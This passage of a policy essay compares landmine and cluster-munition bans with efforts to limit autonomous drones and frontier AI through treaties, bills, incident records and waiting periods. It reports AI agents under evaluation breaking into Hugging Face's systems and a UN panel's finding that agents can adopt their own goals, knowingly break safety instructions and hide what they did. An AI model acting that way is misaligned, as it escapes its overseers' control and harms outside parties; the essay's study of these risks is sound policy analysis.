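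Independent observers could do some of the counting without the army's help. UN human rights monitors in Ukraine already record civilian casualties by type of weapon, with short-range drones as a separate category. They could also record whether a drone had an antenna, a cable or a computer on board, and mark the method of control as unknown when there isn't enough evidence to identify it. But the Harvard clinic reports that funding for humanitarian groups fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2025, which has made it harder to document harm.

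Another model for such a count is the Explosive Weapons Monitor, a civil society project that compiles reported incidents of harm from explosive weapons. It can rely heavily on press reports because witnesses see and hear explosions, but a witness can't tell from an explosion whether software chose the target.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an AI incident monitor, and two of its AI-written summaries show what can go wrong. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls the Chasiv Yar test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, although the claim comes from one developer. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) states that the drone in Zaporizhzhia independently selected the petrol station, but in the Ukrainian reconstruction, a person selected the station and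 the software picked only the final target within it. A monitor for military AI would need people to check its entries and grade the evidence for each part of a claim.

| Attack | Evidence that software chose the target | Evidence of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Weak: the weapon was capable of it | Weak: no death clearly linked to the Kargu-2 |
| Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Moderate: one developer's account | Moderate: a later reconnaissance flight |
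| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Fairly strong: code and wreckage, examined by one side | Strong: three named civilians |

Even a good monitor of this kind would miss most cases, so its total would be a minimum. It would also collect more evidence about drones that crash intact than about those that work. It could still show that a type of weapon is in use and how it fails, as the study of eight M85 shells in Lebanon did for cluster munitions.

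### Whether rules should wait for the data

Supporters of a treaty can reply that waiting for casualty data would repeat the delays of earlier bans. Britain defended its cluster munitions for years without collecting evidence from the field. Armies that use AI have a similar incentive not to collect evidence, and they control far more of it. Governments also banned blinding lasers when there were almost no victims to count.

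Waiting has already made limits harder to accept. In 2021 the Red Cross told governments that armies used autonomous weapons mostly against certain military objects, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. It believed its proposed limits matched this practice, so armies would have had little to give up. By July 2026 Russia was apparently sending such weapons into a city. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the deaths in Zaporizhzhia were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

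The opposing view is that rules made without data may forbid weapons that spare civilians. Christof Heyns made this argument in his 2013 report to the UN, which Rešlová reproduces in part. Its proponents compare machines with the people who would otherwise decide, whose conduct "is not always a very high standard". If machines could follow the law of war better than people do, armies might even have a duty to use them. Some experts still consider these weapons safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026).

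The armies that claim military AI is more precise also hold the records that could prove it. A treaty restricting autonomous attacks on people or in cities could put the burden of proof on those armies, as the drafters of the cluster munition ban did. It could exempt only weapons whose owners publish their results.

A drawback of such a rule is that armies could not gather combat data on uses that the treaty forbade. They would have to rely on trials and on attacks against military objects away from civilians. If an autonomous weapon would protect civilians in a crowded city, the rule might keep it out of use there for years before anyone could show that.

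## Which of these mechanisms carry over to frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2026 these come mainly from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Campaigners and some legislators want to ban the most dangerous forms. They most fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at mental work, because its makers might lose control of it.

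Only part of the landmine method carries over. Campaigners and published incidents have already put frontier AI on the agenda of the UN and the US Congress. But a treaty among willing governments would leave out nearly all the leading developers, which are in the United States and China. Laws in those two countries could bind the developers directly, but they would have to come quickly, because AI could change enormously even in the short time it took to negotiate the landmine treaty.

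### What a prohibition would cover

The Mine Ban Treaty banned a device that armies already owned. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a law banning it has to specify either an ability that no system may have or the steps towards it that companies may not take.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar defines the AI systems it would ban by what they can do. According to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026), the bill would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

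That definition is hard to apply. Current models beat most people at some mental tasks and do badly at others, so whether a model meets it depends on which tasks count. A company may also learn what a model can do only after training it, when the banned system already exists.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposed a draft treaty that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and inspectors would keep track of AI chips. Chips are the nearest thing in AI to a stockpile of mines, because inspectors can count them. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer chips, so the cap would have to fall over time.

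In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025, more than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. The appeal leaves the choice of limits open. *Global call for AI red lines*, an encyclopedia article, lists examples that supporters have suggested, such as AI systems that copy themselves autonomously, the design of bioweapons, and mass surveillance. The 2007 Oslo declaration on cluster munitions was also vague, which helped governments sign it. But the Oslo Process, unlike the Call, included a series of conferences where governments had to settle the details.

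Three further bills were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | What it would prohibit or control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Uses and behaviours that governments have yet to choose | No agreement; deadline at the end of the month |
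| Draft treaty of 2025 | Training above a computing limit; research towards superintelligence | Researchers' proposal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, permanently; the most advanced development, temporarily | Unveiled in September; long odds |
| FRONTIER Act | Models the government finds dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | Bill |
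| SAFE AI Act | Models that fail government standards; growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

MONITOR would make companies show that a model is acceptable before they release it, just as the drafters of the cluster munition ban put the burden of proof on the weapon's owners. MONITOR may be a smaller change than it appears, because Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.

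The SAFE AI Act comes closest to prohibiting a step towards superintelligence. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such research is the main route to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models builds a better one. A regulator could tighten these limits without a new law, which makes them more practical than a fixed definition of superintelligence.

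*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in mid-September senators expected none of the AI bills then before them to move. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). That improves the odds, but bills not passed before then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They would also need two-thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto.

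### What incident records can show

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In the best-known incident of that summer, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, examined that breach in its first thematic brief. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in a real system that summer. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly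 break safety instructions and hide what they did.

Surgeons helped bring about the mine ban by showing how mines injure people, long before anyone had a reliable count of the injured. The Hugging Face case similarly shows how an agent can escape its limits. One well-documented breach is probably more useful to legislators than a long list of minor ones.

Incident totals mean much less. OpenAI's 19 cases are those it looked for, found and chose to publish, so a company that searched less would appear safer. Outsiders also can't calculate a rate, because they don't know how many tasks the agents performed. Public incident databases draw heavily on press reports, so their counts partly depend on what journalists find interesting.

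Most evidence about AI incidents comes from the developers, whereas the surgeons did not work for mine manufacturers. Several remedies are under way or proposed. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a law that makes companies disclose serious incidents and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. He also welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China.

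Even complete records would not settle the main dispute, because the most serious harm people fear, a permanent loss of human control, has not occurred. Doctors could estimate next year's mine injuries from last year's, but nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that way from 19 smaller failures. The UN panel suggests learning from aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes, but it warns that such methods may not be enough for more capable agents. In its brief, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

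Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. Governments banned blinding lasers when there were hardly any victims, but doctors agreed on exactly what those lasers would do to an eye, while AI experts disagree about whether the worst outcome would happen at all. Armies also gave up little by renouncing the lasers, whereas governments expect a great deal from AI.

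### Campaigners with different demands

The landmine campaign asked every government for a total ban with no exceptions. People worried about frontier AI ask for many different things.

| Who | Main demand |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, a campaign group | Licensing, liability, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities |
| 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | Tools that would allow governments to pace development |
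| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | A pause as soon as possible, then a deal with China |
| Amodei | A slower pace, without a pause |

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) sets out the institute's demands and singles out recursive self-improvement as something to halt. The employees' appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools, but leaves open when anyone should use them. In September, American consumer, child-safety and AI safety groups jointly asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for a ban.

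Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car because they can't see the edge.

Campaigning on AI looks more like the small arms campaign, with its many separate demands, than the landmine one. The Global Call has not chosen its red lines, so campaigners could not easily use it to list good and bad governments. There is more agreement on first steps. The AI Futures Project rejects much of Amodei's reasoning but supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators he proposes. A coalition could form around those measures, though they fall far short of a prohibition.

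The AI industry's role in the debate has no parallel in the earlier bans. On 23 September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council for safeguards on the technology they sell. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman's warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied that governments could not ignore such people, because they were right. Their warnings lend the cause some of the credibility that retired generals gave the mine ban. Unlike the generals, who had no mines to sell, their companies have an interest in rules that let them keep building.

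### Willing governments and what they control

Two days before that meeting, as Aguirre notes, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. That is a respectable start, given that Canada's first conference on mines had 50 participants, but key countries are missing. Most of the largest mine producers signed the Mine Ban Treaty and had something to give up, whereas most governments have no frontier AI developer to restrain.

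In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, Chinese developers could catch up within a year of an American halt. A ban can therefore last only if both countries take part, whatever other countries do.

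Neither the United States nor China has offered to join a ban. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a technology clique that would force other countries to take sides, and urged governments to promote open-source models. Openly published models make a ban harder to enforce, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep it.

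Other countries do control things the developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips used for AI. A supplier could in principle refuse to serve developers that ignored a safety rule. But chips already in data centres would keep working, so the refusal would take years to have much effect. ASML's machines also contain American parts, and Taiwan depends on American military support, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments would risk a great deal by using this leverage against American companies.

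Governments can more easily put pressure on companies by controlling their access to customers. Aguirre wants every country to shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. The European Union can already do something like this under its AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules and restrict or withdraw its model.

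Market rules work best on models that companies sell. A developer could keep its strongest model off the European market and still use it in its laboratory to speed up AI research, which is what many supporters of a ban fear most. Europe could make access to its market depend on how the company behaves everywhere, including inside the laboratory. It would then need inspectors in California, or at least reports it could trust from American auditors.

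The willing governments also have mixed motives. At the General Assembly, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for stronger oversight. In the same speech, he urged every region to develop its own computing power and language models. Few of the governments that led the landmine ban were trying to build up a landmine industry.

### The UN, summits and national law

The Security Council is an unlikely source of limits on AI, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The General Assembly could open treaty talks by majority vote, as it did on nuclear weapons. But a treaty without those two countries would have the same main weakness as the nuclear ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

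So far the UN has created bodies that study and discuss AI. Its scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Governments, companies and NGOs then met in Geneva for two days at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) previewed the meeting as a debate on how to regulate AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Dialogue's new co-chairs were planning a second round in November. Neither body has a mandate to write a treaty. In the terms used for earlier bans, frontier AI has reached the international agenda but not negotiation.

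At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, leading companies promised to define the level of risk they would treat as intolerable, and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. At the Paris summit in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Miliband says it will put AI at the centre of the discussions. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block an agreement.

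The Council of Europe also opened a regional treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. It does not ban any kind of frontier model, and members do not have to apply it to national security.

The United States could bind most of the leading developers through national law, without asking any other government. California has passed a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and its governor signed an order in September to speed up its use. Going to Congress or a state legislature may therefore be the frontier AI equivalent of leaving the consensus forum. American law would not cover China, but it would give American negotiators something to offer, and inspectors could practise in the United States before a treaty relied on them.

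### Anthropic's six-week delay

Early national steps on mines, such as the American export ban of 1992, gave campaigners examples to show other governments. Anthropic has tried something similar. In November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its goals match what people intend) and to protect it from theft.

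Forecasters expect the six-week delay by itself to postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so a later training run can use better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

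Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the delay for two earlier milestones.

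| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait, each new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait, each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

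A waiting period has limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures are uncertain, and both groups used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results aren't independent. They still suggest that Amodei's measures would fall well short of the "extra year or two" he hoped to gain in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

A first step may be better judged by what it leads to than by counting days. The American ban on exporting mines can't have prevented many injuries by itself, but it mattered because other countries followed. Amodei hopes AI companies will follow each other in the same way, and argues that rivals adopt safety practices once job candidates and customers favour companies that have them. Lifland also sees value in practising a waiting period before anyone needs a long one.

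The comparison is too favorable to Anthropic in two ways. A country that renounced mines usually did so by law or declared policy, which outsiders could hold it to, while a company can reverse its decision at its next board meeting. Renouncing mines also did not give a country's rivals a lead. A six-week wait uses up much of the lead of a company only a few months ahead, even if it hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives. A company acting alone can't wait long enough to make much difference without falling behind, which is the main argument for a rule that covers every company.

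### How far AI could advance during the talks

The evaluation group METR measures AI models by the length of task they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length is up to 27 hours for the best public models and doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, the length after *m* months will be up to 27 × 2^(*m*/3.6) hours.

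| Process | Months | Rise in task length | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban, invitation to signing | 14 | 15-fold | 400 hours |
| SAFE AI Act, passage to most measures | 18 | 32-fold | 860 hours |
| New mandate on autonomous weapons | 24 | 100-fold | 2,700 hours |
| Mine ban, invitation to entry into force | 29 | 260-fold | 7,000 hours |

Four hundred hours is ten weeks of full-time work, and 2,700 hours is well over a year. If negotiators began with a ban on models that can handle 100-hour tasks, developers would pass that limit in about seven months, halfway through talks as quick as those on mines. A treaty would do better to set up a body that can revise its limits, as the SAFE AI Act does.

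The calculation assumes a steady trend, and the result is very sensitive to the rate. Over 14 months, task length would rise 5-fold if it doubled every six months, but about 220-fold if it doubled every 1.8 months. A faster rate is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an earlier report on Anthropic in which METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

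It also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of what matters. Most involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Models did much worse at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A model that can work 15 times as long is also not necessarily 15 times as dangerous. The table is a reasonable guide to how quickly a technical definition would go out of date, but not to how quickly the danger would grow.

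### Resilience or prohibition first

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would draw a different lesson from those figures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital or a bank takes years to change how it works, however good the newest model is. They accept that AI may automate AI research but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence and want institutions reformed to provide it.

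This argument is strong for jobs and public services, where someone has to decide to use the AI, but weaker for an agent that breaks out of a test. Hugging Face, for example, had not decided to adopt the agents that entered its systems.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, because he believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would do this partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

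The plan depends heavily on how China would respond, which there is little evidence about. In public, China has opposed American dominance more clearly than it has opposed limits on AI. An incident hotline would be a modest test of whether the two governments can cooperate at all.

Governments can start building resilience without China's agreement. Repairing vulnerable software would help against criminals as well as escaped AI agents. But if Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations change slowly, organisations will also be slow to build defences. For example, a hospital that needs five years to adopt AI may need as long to protect itself from AI used by others.
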